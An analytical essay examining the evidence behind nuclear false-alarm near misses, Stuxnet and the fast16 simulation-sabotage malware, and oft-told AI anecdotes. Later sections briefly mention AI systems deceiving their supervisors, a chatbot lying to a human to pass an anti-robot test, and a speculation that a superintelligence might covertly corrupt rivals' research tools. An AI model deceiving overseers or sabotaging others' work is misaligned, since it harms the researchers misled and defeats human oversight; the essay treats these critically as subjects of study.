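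The alarm of 3 June 1980 has a clearer cause. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

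The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, adds that a Pentagon display later showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Officers were suspicious from the start because the sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' screens disagreed. The alarm still led to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

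The evidence for the Norwegian rocket alarm is thinner. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended within minutes, once the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. If Yeltsin was right, this warning reached a higher level of command than either of the American ones. But no Russian counterpart to Brown's memos appears to be public, and a politician's remark to reporters is a weak substitute. Chatham House draws the modest lesson that countries need to share information about launches even when relations are good.

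One famous story is hard to match to any one of these alarms. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980. June fits better, because of the hour and because 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which belong to the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two.

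Odom also received a frightening call, at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, about a single missile off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Someone compiling a list of incidents from memoirs could easily count the same night twice.

### Able Archer 83: a near miss that keeps changing

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It is on the list of 13 because Soviet officials may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. Opinions of its danger have changed several times as new records have come out.

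The early accounts relied heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. During the exercise, the KGB sent its stations an urgent message wrongly reporting that American forces had gone on alert. The CIA's leaders at first dismissed the Soviet war scare as propaganda. But in 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board, after about 100 interviews, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

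Historians later gained access to the Soviet and East European archives and found much less than this suggested. The relevant Politburo records do not mention Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then one of the most senior Soviet officers, could not remember it, although he remembered the larger NATO exercises that autumn as dangerous. He said he had never thought war was imminent. The general Soviet fear of an attack is much better documented. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981.

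In 2021, the State Department released a memo by Leonard Perroots, who had been intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) reports that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons", and that crews had loaded real bombs onto several aircraft. Perroots's superior was about to raise the American alert in response, but Perroots advised him to wait.

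Kaplan concludes that top Soviet leaders believed the exercise was real, but the new evidence of an order to one air army does not establish what anyone in Moscow believed. Kaplan also describes an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers as part of Able Archer, while Lewis and colleagues place it in an earlier exercise, Reforger. American and British intercepts support the claim about the loaded bombs. The claim that Perroots prevented a war is weaker because it depends on what would have followed a higher American alert.

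The evidence now available does not support the claim that the Soviet Union was about to strike during Able Archer. An accident, a misunderstanding between local commanders or a matching American alert could still have started a war that no leader intended. Because important Soviet and Western files are still secret, the best entry for Able Archer in a table of near misses would be "unknown", which makes it hard to calculate a total.

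### Fragile luck or working safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues read the history as a series of lucky escapes. They argue that individuals, often disobeying the rules, have "saved the day" several times, and conclude that accidental nuclear use is more likely than most people had thought. They acknowledge that their list might be complete or might be only the visible part of "a much larger iceberg".

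One case on the list shows why each entry needs checking. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls, a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviets had broken the code, and he did not report the warning. Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the signal and did report it, and the handler's superiors only made further checks. So although Cowell's decision resembles Petrov's, his silence cannot be what prevented a war.

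The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, makes a better argument for fragility. He sees the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as symptoms of design faults in the command system, and argues that they could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thinks officials learned too little from them because it was easier to blame a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape.

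Brown's private memos partly support Sagan. Brown told Carter that the June alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". The software that engineers installed after 3 June to catch the error failed to catch it on 6 June. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would one day lead someone to ignore a real one. He wanted to make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent and that the world had not repeatedly stood on the brink. Hart and Goldwater had said much the same about June 1980. They thought that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war, that starting the bombers' engines was a sensible way to protect the aircraft, and that many further decisions were needed before the bombers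 could attack.

GAO, Congress's auditor, sounded more alarmed. It wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But the 1981 report is mostly about buying computers and does not explain how a crisis nearly happened. Hart and Goldwater went through the events almost minute by minute, so their judgement deserves more weight.

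Sagan and Tertrais can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree, because when one check misses a false alarm and the next catches it, the system has both failed and succeeded. The important question is whether the checks could fail together. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in NORAD's computers and message equipment, while the sensors kept working and some of them reported directly to the other command posts. These incidents are good evidence that the system could handle this kind of fault, but poor evidence about a fault in the sensors themselves during a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. Tertrais therefore has the stronger argument about whether the United States nearly launched its missiles in those years. Sagan is right that engineering cannot eliminate false alarms, and Brown warned Carter to expect more.

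### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that *n* events have happened and none has led to war. Statisticians can work out how high the chance of war per event could have been without making that clean record very surprising. By convention, "very surprising" means a probability of 5%. If *p* is the chance of war per event, then:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 13 near misses, *p* comes to about 21%. This is the 95% upper bound. For large numbers it is very close to 3 divided by *n*, so 3,000 routine alerts without a war give about 0.1%. The same history produces very different answers, depending on what the writer counts:

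| What counts as an event | Events without a war | Upper bound per event |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| Near misses listed by Lewis and colleagues | 13 | 21% |
| Crises and incidents reviewed by Tertrais | 49 | 6% |
| Display conferences about possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Routine display conferences in the same period | 3,703 | 0.08% |

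A writer who wants a frightening number and a writer who wants a soothing one can both find it here without misreporting anything.

These are upper limits, and quoting them as estimates would be a mistake. Thirteen near misses without a war do not show that each had a 21% chance of ending in one. If the real chance were 1%, the world would get through all 13 about 88% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, about 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore about 0.9, so the clean record barely helps in choosing between them.

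The 0.08% at the bottom of the table would still allow two wars a year, because routine conferences took place about 2,470 times a year. The 13 near misses are spread over 40 years, and at 21% each they would allow one war every 15 years. These results differ almost entirely because the two periods have different lengths. Whichever events we count, *T* years without a war rule out a rate much above 3/*T* wars a year. The 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test give a limit of about 4% a year.

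A longer list of near misses does not by itself change the limit on the yearly risk. The cases can still help if somebody studies how many safeguards each one got past and how reliable the remaining ones were, though this takes much longer than counting them.

### Events that are neither independent nor alike

The formula assumes that the events are independent, meaning that getting through one doesn't change the probability of getting through another. Four of the 13 near misses come from October and November 1962, when the same leaders were managing the same crisis and its aftermath. Counting those four as one event leaves ten and raises the limit from 21% to 26%. In the extreme case, if a single hidden factor decided all 13 outcomes, they would count as one observation and the limit would be 95%.

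It also treats every event as equally risky. Suppose that 3,700 alerts are harmless and three others, during severe crises, each have a 10% chance of causing a war. The average chance per alert is 0.008%, but the chance of at least one war is 27%. The upper bound still holds for the average, but an official who used it to judge the next alarm during a severe crisis would badly underestimate the risk.

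The risk may also change over time. The forum essay *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that it has fallen. A reader replied that China's adoption of launch on warning raises the risk by at least half, and that three rival nuclear powers are less stable than two. Both the figure and the trend are hard to establish, but if the risk has changed much in either direction, the alarms of 1980 don't fairly represent future ones.

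### The histories that nobody wrote

A more unsettling problem is that some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Suppose 1,000 worlds each go through 13 near misses, and any war kills everyone. About 50 worlds survive if each near miss has a 21% chance of causing war, and about 880 survive if the chance is 1%. Historians in every surviving world would see 13 near misses and no wars whatever the risk had been, so one can argue that their clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and that the upper bounds in the table are worthless.

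Philosophers disagree about this selection effect. Some argue that survival is still evidence of low risk, because a person is more likely to be alive to ask the question if the risk was low. The effect also depends on the size of the disaster, and it applies fully only to a war that would leave no one to study it. If a single warhead had exploded by accident over one city, historians would have survived to record it, so the fact that this has never happened is evidence against a high risk of such accidents.

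Secrecy also distorts the list. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they note that Britain and the United States attract more scrutiny partly because they release more information. A country may therefore have no known near misses because it is careful or because it keeps them secret.

### Carrying the numbers over to AI

Writers on AI more often imply that mistakes were frequent than cite a rate, as Fujimoto and Benz do when they appeal to a history full of military mistakes. Chatham House is more specific, and one of the lessons it draws from Petrov's alarm is that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. That lesson is about how a system can fail, so it does not depend on how many false alarms there were.

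Anyone who applies a rate from the nuclear alarms to AI has to assume much more. AI accidents would have to happen about as often as the nuclear alarms and have about as many safeguards between the first error and the disaster, and those safeguards would have to be about as independent. Suppose two checks each miss one error in 100. If they fail independently, one error in 10,000 gets past both. If both checks are copies of the same AI model and miss the same errors, one in 100 does. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's messages with sensors that the faulty chip did not affect. An AI system may or may not have anything similar.

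The kind of error also matters. The chip scattered 2s at random, and the nonsensical pattern helped the officers recognise a malfunction. A modern AI system could produce a false warning that looks plausible. Some researchers also worry about AI systems that deceive their supervisors, and we can't estimate how well human checks would work against deception from their clean record against broken hardware.

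The repairs made after the false alarms of June 1980 are easier to apply to AI than the rates, because a designer of AI systems can copy them without knowing how close anyone came to war. Before the alarms, NORAD's staff had no way to see what their computers were sending to the other command posts. Engineers gave them a display that showed it, and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero.

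## Separating an event from its effects: Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet is one of the best-documented cases of a state sabotaging another's technology with software. Security researchers have the code, and international inspectors recorded trouble at the Iranian enrichment plant it targeted. Iran's president admitted that enemy software had caused problems with some centrifuges. But people still disagree about how the attack affected Iran's nuclear programme. Some say the worm set it back two years, and at least one analyst thinks Iran benefited overall.

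### What the code did, and how anyone knows

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors turn about a thousand times a second. Iran grouped its standard model, the IR-1, into cascades of 164 machines. Industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens set the speed of the centrifuges' motors.

Stuxnet took over those controllers. It commanded the motors to run much too fast for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, then commanded them to slow almost to a stop. After another 27 days, it repeated the sequence. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Stuxnet also fed the operators false data, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 Zetter Zero Day article by the journalist who had questioned Reed about the pipeline.

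Anyone with the right skills can examine Stuxnet's code, unlike the software in the pipeline story, and it contains several clues to its target. Langner (2010), a German specialist in industrial control systems, found that the code stores data in six blocks of 164 entries, and 164 is the number of centrifuges in an IR-1 cascade. The code also contains the number 1,064, which matches the IR-1's standard frequency in hertz, as reported by a government official who followed Iran's programme. The official gave that figure to a Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, in mid-2008. Nobody had publicly identified the worm by then, so the official could not have taken the number from published analyses of it.

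The one gap in the case was that the institute could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of motor-control equipment that Stuxnet searches for. The international inspectors did not know either, so if Natanz was the target, whoever built Stuxnet must have had better information about the plant than they did. By the end of 2010 Langner considered it "beyond reasonable doubt" that somebody had built Stuxnet to damage Iranian centrifuges, and that conclusion has held up well.

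### Where the thousand centrifuges come from

The figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, December 2010). The title is a question, and the subtitle calls the work a preliminary assessment.

They used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz. Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They inferred that these machines had broken, and that more had broken than usual. They wrote that the breakage "could have resulted" from Stuxnet.

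The inspectors' records support the number of machines, but the cause is an inference. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports that the inspectors' cameras showed workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. This makes it more believable that the machines broke, but it doesn't show what broke them, since the cameras would have recorded the same crates after a bad batch of parts.

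Albright and colleagues considered whether the centrifuges failed because Iran had used bad parts or built them poorly. Nearly all the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, module A26. They thought this explanation possible but unlikely, because an older module had run fairly well and because poor workmanship would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

They also doubted whether the attack would have worked as written. At 1,410 hertz, the highest speed in the code, an IR-1 rotor would probably fly apart. But the code raised the speed by only about 0.35 hertz per second, or roughly 317 hertz in 15 minutes. Starting from the normal range of 1,007 to 1,064 hertz, the motors would have reached 1,324 to 1,381. The rotors might still have broken from vibration, unless the plant's other safety systems prevented it.

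IR-1 centrifuges also often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to 10% could fail in a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 machines would lose about 220 in three months and 435 in six. If Iran replaced the 1,000 machines over three months, about 780 of the losses were unusual; if it took six months, about 565 were. On these figures, Stuxnet broke well under 1,000 centrifuges, even if it caused all the unusual losses.

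The "normal" rate in this calculation may include earlier sabotage. In 2010 the institute believed that Stuxnet had arrived in 2009, so it treated reports of frequent breakage in 2008 as evidence of how the machines behaved without it. But according to Zetter's *Zero Day*, a Dutch agent had secretly installed a version at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner 2013) also describes a subtler variant that was in Iranian control systems as early as 2007. If an early version was breaking machines in 2008, the true normal rate was lower and Stuxnet did more damage than the calculation suggests.

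Iranian officials' statements do little to establish how many centrifuges Stuxnet damaged. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges". A few days earlier, the head of Iran's atomic agency had said that his staff caught the virus before it did any harm. Ahmadinejad's statement is more believable because it was embarrassing, but "a limited number" could mean 50 or 1,000.

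Some accounts soon dropped the uncertainty. The Christian Science Monitor kept it, writing that the worm "may have destroyed as many as 1,000" machines. An Infosecurity Magazine headline from the same period, *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*, changed "could have" to "likely". In a review of 2011 on *David Albright's Blog*, Albright and a colleague wrote that the attack "likely destroyed" 1,000. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, states without qualification that Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges unusable, and adds that Iran could still enrich uranium. An editor's note to Langner's 2013 article, however, says that the worm "crippled" Iran's enrichment efforts.

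### A tenth or a fifth

Albright and colleagues described the 1,000 machines as a little over a tenth of the plant. In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Stuxnet appeared to have wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. In June 2012 David Sanger gave the figures behind that fraction in the same newspaper, nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges that Iran had spinning at the time to purify uranium.

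The number of broken machines is the same in both versions. The difference is in what the writers divided it by, since Iran had installed far more centrifuges than it was using. The institute's summary of the inspectors' data allows several totals, if we assume that all 18 cascades in the older module were enriching throughout 2009:

| Centrifuges counted in the total | Total | Share represented by 1,000 |
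|---|---|---|
| Installed, November 2009 | 8,692 | 12% |
| Enriching or spinning empty in the two main modules, November 2009 | 5,904 | 17% |
| Enriching, June 2009 | 4,920 | 20% |
| Enriching, November 2009 | 3,936 | 25% |

The "5,000" is therefore a good match for the number of centrifuges enriching uranium in June 2009, several months before most of the visible breakage, but it was out of date by November.

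A bigger problem is that the total mostly left out the broken machines. In November 2009, six of the 18 cascades in module A26 were enriching and 12 were under vacuum, which usually means spinning without uranium. By February, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, but six were still enriching, so the disconnected ones were almost certainly among the 12 under vacuum. Some machines in the working cascades may also have broken, but if Iran replaced them quickly, the inspectors' figures would not show it.

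The claim that Iran lost a tenth of its installed centrifuges to Stuxnet is closer to the records than the claim that it lost a fifth, and is safer to repeat. The larger figure also sounds as though Iran lost a fifth of its production.

### Did Iran make less enriched uranium?

Albright and colleagues found that Iran's rate of production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were breaking, and stayed up for months. In *What Cyber Attack?*, Jones (2011) reviewed the inspectors' next report and found that production was steady.

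Fewer than half of the installed centrifuges were enriching in November 2009, so Iran could lose many of the others without losing any output at first. The effects would appear later, in used-up spare parts and a slower expansion. In a February 2011 update that Dawn quotes, the institute concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expected growth and used up part of a limited supply of centrifuges, but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium.

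Iran Times pointed out that PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, quoted only the second half of that finding. Writers could be equally selective whether they wanted Stuxnet to have succeeded or failed.

The most thorough sceptic is Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she analysed the inspectors' data and called the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She thought the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She also argued that Stuxnet had probably helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its security and persuading the rest of the world that the programme had stalled.

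Her first conclusion is well supported, but the second is much harder to prove. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered. But Iran was already expanding its program before the attack and might have expanded it faster otherwise, so the growth doesn't show that the attack had no effect.

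Physics Today also mentions the main reply to Barzashka, from intelligence agencies that said Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production. The agencies may have had better information than she did, but outsiders can't check it, and some agencies may have been judging their own work. The inspectors' data slightly supports their claim. Between February and August 2010, Iran fed more uranium into its machines for each unit of enriched product, so the plant had become less efficient. Albright and colleagues said nobody knew whether Stuxnet was the cause.

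In his 2013 article "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare", Jon Lindsay judged the worm's effects on enrichment to be modest and temporary. He also argued that the effort it took showed how hard such attacks are, which gives an advantage to strong states with good intelligence services. The political scientist Lucas Kello believed that cyber weapons were revolutionising international politics, and he and Lindsay debated this in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Better centrifuge data would not settle their dispute, because it is mostly about what other states will be able to do in future.

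Estimates of Stuxnet's effect range from a two-year delay to Barzashka's "net benefit" to Iran. Langner told the Jerusalem Post in December 2010 that Stuxnet had set the programme back two years. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, though other experts doubted it. The institute's 2011 update describes a delay to the plant's expansion during 2010.

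Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. A plant may expand a year late without delaying a bomb if its builders have a faster route. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, written in early 2011, judged that Iran was unlikely to rush for a bomb at Natanz in 2011 or 2012 because inspectors would notice. A secret site with better centrifuges was more worrying, and might have made Iran ready to build a bomb by 2012 or 2013. Breaking old machines at Natanz would have done little to slow work there. Anyone who quotes a delay should therefore say what was late and compared with what plan.

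### fast16: sabotage by wrong answers

Unlike Stuxnet, which attacked machines, fast16 attacked calculations. *fast16*, published in April 2026 by the American security company SentinelOne, describes a program with components dated July and August 2005 by their creation dates. The program's central part cannot run on Windows 7 or later, which fits those dates.

The fast16 program installed itself on a computer and copied itself to others on the same network. When a computer loaded certain engineering software, fast16 altered the software's instructions so that it calculated wrong results. Spreading was important because a careful engineer might repeat a calculation on another computer. If fast16 was on both computers, both would produce the same wrong answer.

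SentinelOne could not say for certain which software fast16 targeted. It searched a large collection of programs from the period for the instruction patterns in fast16, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. Symantec found that fast16 alters results only in simulations of high explosives, and only after the simulated material passes a density that, it says, uranium can reach only inside an imploding nuclear weapon.

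A separate analysis offers some support because it singled out the number 19.0 before Symantec had offered an explanation. In April, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the part of the code that alters the physics. Reversemode (2026) recalled in June that this work had identified 19.0 as an important reference value, but not the physical process it belonged to. Uranium weighs about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, but so do tungsten and gold, so the number could not have identified uranium by itself.

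The size of the errors is easy to misreport. One of the routines described by Symantec reduces the calculated pressure to 1% of its true value, but only if the material reaches twice the threshold density. Between the threshold and that point, the reduction grows linearly with density. A simulation that went 10% past the threshold, as Symantec's own test did, would lose about 10% of the pressure. TechLetters' *Fast16 sabotaged nuclear simulations* says that fast16 cut results to between 1% and 42% of their true values, which treats the maximum reductions from these gradual routines as typical. Another routine does cut its values to a tenth immediately, which an expert might well have noticed.

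### What the code does not show

The code shows what fast16 would do to a simulation. People often also claim that somebody used it, that the United States made it, that Iran was the target, and that it did damage. The evidence for these four claims varies widely.

Somebody very likely used fast16. A list stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017 gave the agency's hackers instructions for when they came across particular files on a computer they had broken into. The entry for fast16 read, "Nothing to see here – carry on". There would be little reason to list a program that had never been deployed. Symantec also found that fast16 could recognise up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that its makers had added an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the victims had gone back to the older version because they distrusted their results, and the attackers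 had added it in response. Symantec offers this only as anecdotal evidence.

The NSA list also makes an American or allied origin likely. It was meant to keep American hackers from colliding with other people's operations, and it marked some files as friendly. But an instruction to ignore a program does not establish who wrote it. Symantec does not name a country as the maker or the target.

The case for Iran is reasonable but relies heavily on a single institute. SentinelOne connected LS-DYNA to Iran through published reports on Iranian nuclear modelling, apparently including a review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). That review covers recent Iranian studies, so it can't show what engineers were using in 2005. Symantec thanks the same institute for its expertise, and Zetter Zero Day quotes its president, Albright, as saying that academic publications show both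 programs in use in Iran at the time. The institute knows this subject well and may be right, but the reports naming Iran are not independent of one another.

The timing is also debatable. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the dates in fast16. German and Israeli agencies believed that Iran had restarted it in 2005, and Albright thinks that it continued on a smaller scale, mainly in computer simulations. The attackers only had to believe that the work was going on, whether or not it was.

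Nobody has shown that fast16 did any damage. Symantec says that the users' reaction "remains unclear", although it concludes that fast16 would probably have delayed a weapon. How fast16 would have misled users is also uncertain. According to Zetter Zero Day, it made successful simulations look like failures, so that engineers would waste time fixing a design that worked. In Symantec's test, however, the altered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether users would have seen false failures, false successes or just odd results.

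In 2018 Israel published a video of a simulated implosion from documents it had taken from Iran, and in June 2026 Reversemode considered whether the video shows a simulation that fast16 had altered. A clear match would link fast16 to Iran and prove that it altered at least one simulation there, but it would not show how long anyone was fooled.

Headlines and summaries often present these inferences as facts:

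- Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls an American origin probable, but says flatly that the program "was deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet".
- SecurityWeek reports that it "was used in an attack in 2005". The code gives only the date when its makers built it.
- TechLetters follows Symantec's description of the target closely, but inserts the word "Iran's" before "nuclear weapon design".
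- Zetter Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are "certain" the target was Iran. In the next paragraph Albright says that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

WIRED was more careful in *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and the "may have" doesn't make the headline less interesting.

### The Chinese objections

The Chinese security company Antiy responded in April with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which praises SentinelOne's technical work but raises one objection about dates and another about motives.

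The objection about dates is correct. SentinelOne says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but it counts from fast16's creation to Stuxnet's discovery. Stuxnet's makers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005 and tested it in early 2006. Zetter Zero Day describes the two programs as contemporaries. Symantec puts the gap between the oldest parts of fast16 and Stuxnet's first activity at about two years.

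Antiy also objects that SentinelOne timed its announcement to frighten Iran, when negotiations were close to collapse and war seemed possible. It points to SentinelOne's government contracts and to executives who have advised government bodies. These ties are good reasons to read the company's claims carefully, but they are not evidence of a plan. The timing could also be explained by the research itself, because SentinelOne's researcher found the file in 2019 and failed for years to understand it, until he and a colleague tried using AI.

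Antiy has interests too. A SentinelOne researcher had publicly mocked a term that Antiy uses for very capable state hackers, and Antiy uses a section of its reply to argue that fast16 proves the term is sound. It also complains about a SentinelOne report that named it alongside other Chinese firms. It criticises SentinelOne for hinting at American responsibility, yet calls that responsibility a "fundamental fact" without adding any evidence.

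Some of Antiy's technical claims now look doubtful. Antiy treated SentinelOne's three candidate targets as confirmed, and theorized from them that the United States meant to make bridges and dams fail years later. A Chinese company's concern is understandable, since PKPM is widely used in China. But Symantec's later analysis suggests that fast16 targeted explosives simulations, and does not support the theory that it was meant to sabotage bridges. Antiy also says that fast16 made changes beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec found far larger changes.

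### What writers on AI can use

Writing on AI often cites Stuxnet as proof that software can damage physical equipment. A single centrifuge broken by Stuxnet would be enough to prove this. Another example avoids the argument about Natanz. In March 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory staged a cyberattack on a large electrical generator and physically destroyed hardware, as Lewis (2020) recalls in an article on Stuxnet. Because the engineers ran the attack themselves, the cause of the damage is known.

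The claim that states secretly sabotage each other's strategic technology requires even less evidence, because a state only has to have made an attempt, even a failed one. The claim would therefore hold even if Barzashka were right about everything. Stuxnet is strong evidence of such an attempt because building it required detailed knowledge of a secret plant, and fast16 is good supporting evidence.

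By contrast, the claim that sabotage can hold a rival back needs evidence that an attack caused a delay. Natanz is poor evidence of this, since output rose during the attack and nobody agrees on the delay. fast16 is weaker still, because nobody knows what it achieved. The proposal that states deter one another by sabotaging AI projects depends on sabotage causing significant delays, because the threat of a brief inconvenience would deter very few governments.

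Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the case to more imaginative use in *Import AI 457*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter. He summarised SentinelOne's findings and wrote that "this is how a superintelligence might prevent others from coming into existence". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Clark's idea is that such an AI might want to stop rivals from appearing, much as nuclear states want to stop others from getting the bomb, and might do it by hiding subtle errors in the tools that researchers use.

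Clark says "might", and he offers fast16 as an illustration of a method. The code is enough for that, because it shows that about 20 years ago people could write a program that corrupted a narrow kind of research and left everything else on the computer working normally. If Clark went on to say that the method works, he would need fast16 to have delayed someone's bomb, and he would also need a reason to think the method would work on AI research.

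There is good reason to doubt that it would. A team designing a nuclear weapon can't easily set one off to check its simulation, so wrong answers may go unnoticed for a long time, whereas AI researchers can test the model they have trained. SentinelOne also notes that checking a calculation on a separate system would have defeated fast16, and AI researchers in many places run similar experiments on computers that share no network.

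But the next item in Clark's newsletter suggests that testing doesn't catch everything. Researchers at a company called Tilde found that Muon, a method for adjusting an AI model during training, could permanently disable many of the model's artificial neurons, more than one in four by the 500th step of training. The models still worked, so a developer who only checked that they ran well could miss the loss. When the researchers corrected the fault, their models did better.

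Nobody planted that flaw, and outside researchers found it and published a fix. It is still better evidence for Clark's worry than fast16 is, because it comes from AI research and its effect was measured.

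## Checking stories about AI systems against the original record

Stories about AI systems are not always easier to check than Cold War stories, even though the events are more recent and computers can keep a log of what happened. People tell of a neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather, a chatbot that lied to a human worker to get past an anti-robot test, and an American drone that attacked its own operator in a simulation. The chatbot story has a full transcript, but the man who told the drone story withdrew it, and nobody has found any record of the tank story.

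### The tank detector that learned the weather

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, adjusting many internal numbers until its answers are right. In a common version of the story, the US Army wanted a network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the ones without tanks on sunny days.

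The story is often told as a warning about dataset bias, a flaw in the training examples that lets a program get the right answers for the wrong reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used it to illustrate what he called one of the field's most fundamental problems, but admitted he had never found an original source.

The essayist Gwern Branwen looked for an original record of the story about a neural network trained to detect tanks, and collected more than 20 tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The oldest printed versions that describe the whole episode date from 1992. In an essay that year, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is an older name for neural network research). Kaufman (2015) noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same words in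 a book published the same year, but left out "the legend of". Someone who read only the book could have taken the story as fact.

The details change from one telling to the next:

| Detail | Versions in circulation |
|---|---|
| Date | The 1960s, the 1980s, the 1991 Gulf War |
| The network's task | Finding tanks among trees; telling American tanks from Soviet ones; telling real tanks from plywood ones |
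| What it learned instead | Sunshine meant tanks; cloud meant tanks; morning shadows meant tanks; the two rolls of film had come out differently |
| How people found out | New photographs; a failed demonstration to the military; unmanned tanks that fired at everything |

Variation alone doesn't prove that a story is false. Accounts of the submarine B-59 also contradict one another, even though B-59 existed. But those accounts come from named men who served on the Soviet submarines, whereas nobody who tells the tank story names a researcher, a laboratory or a report. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, came closest in 2011. He first told a similar story about music, in which he had personally spotted the flaw in a friend's experiment, but he attributed the tank story only to "one of our research institutions".

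The tank story may have begun as an objection raised at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a talk he had heard in Los Angeles some 50 years earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin had stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had tested this. Branwen suggests that as people repeated the objection, they came to present it as a finding, and then invented an account of how the researchers discovered their mistake.

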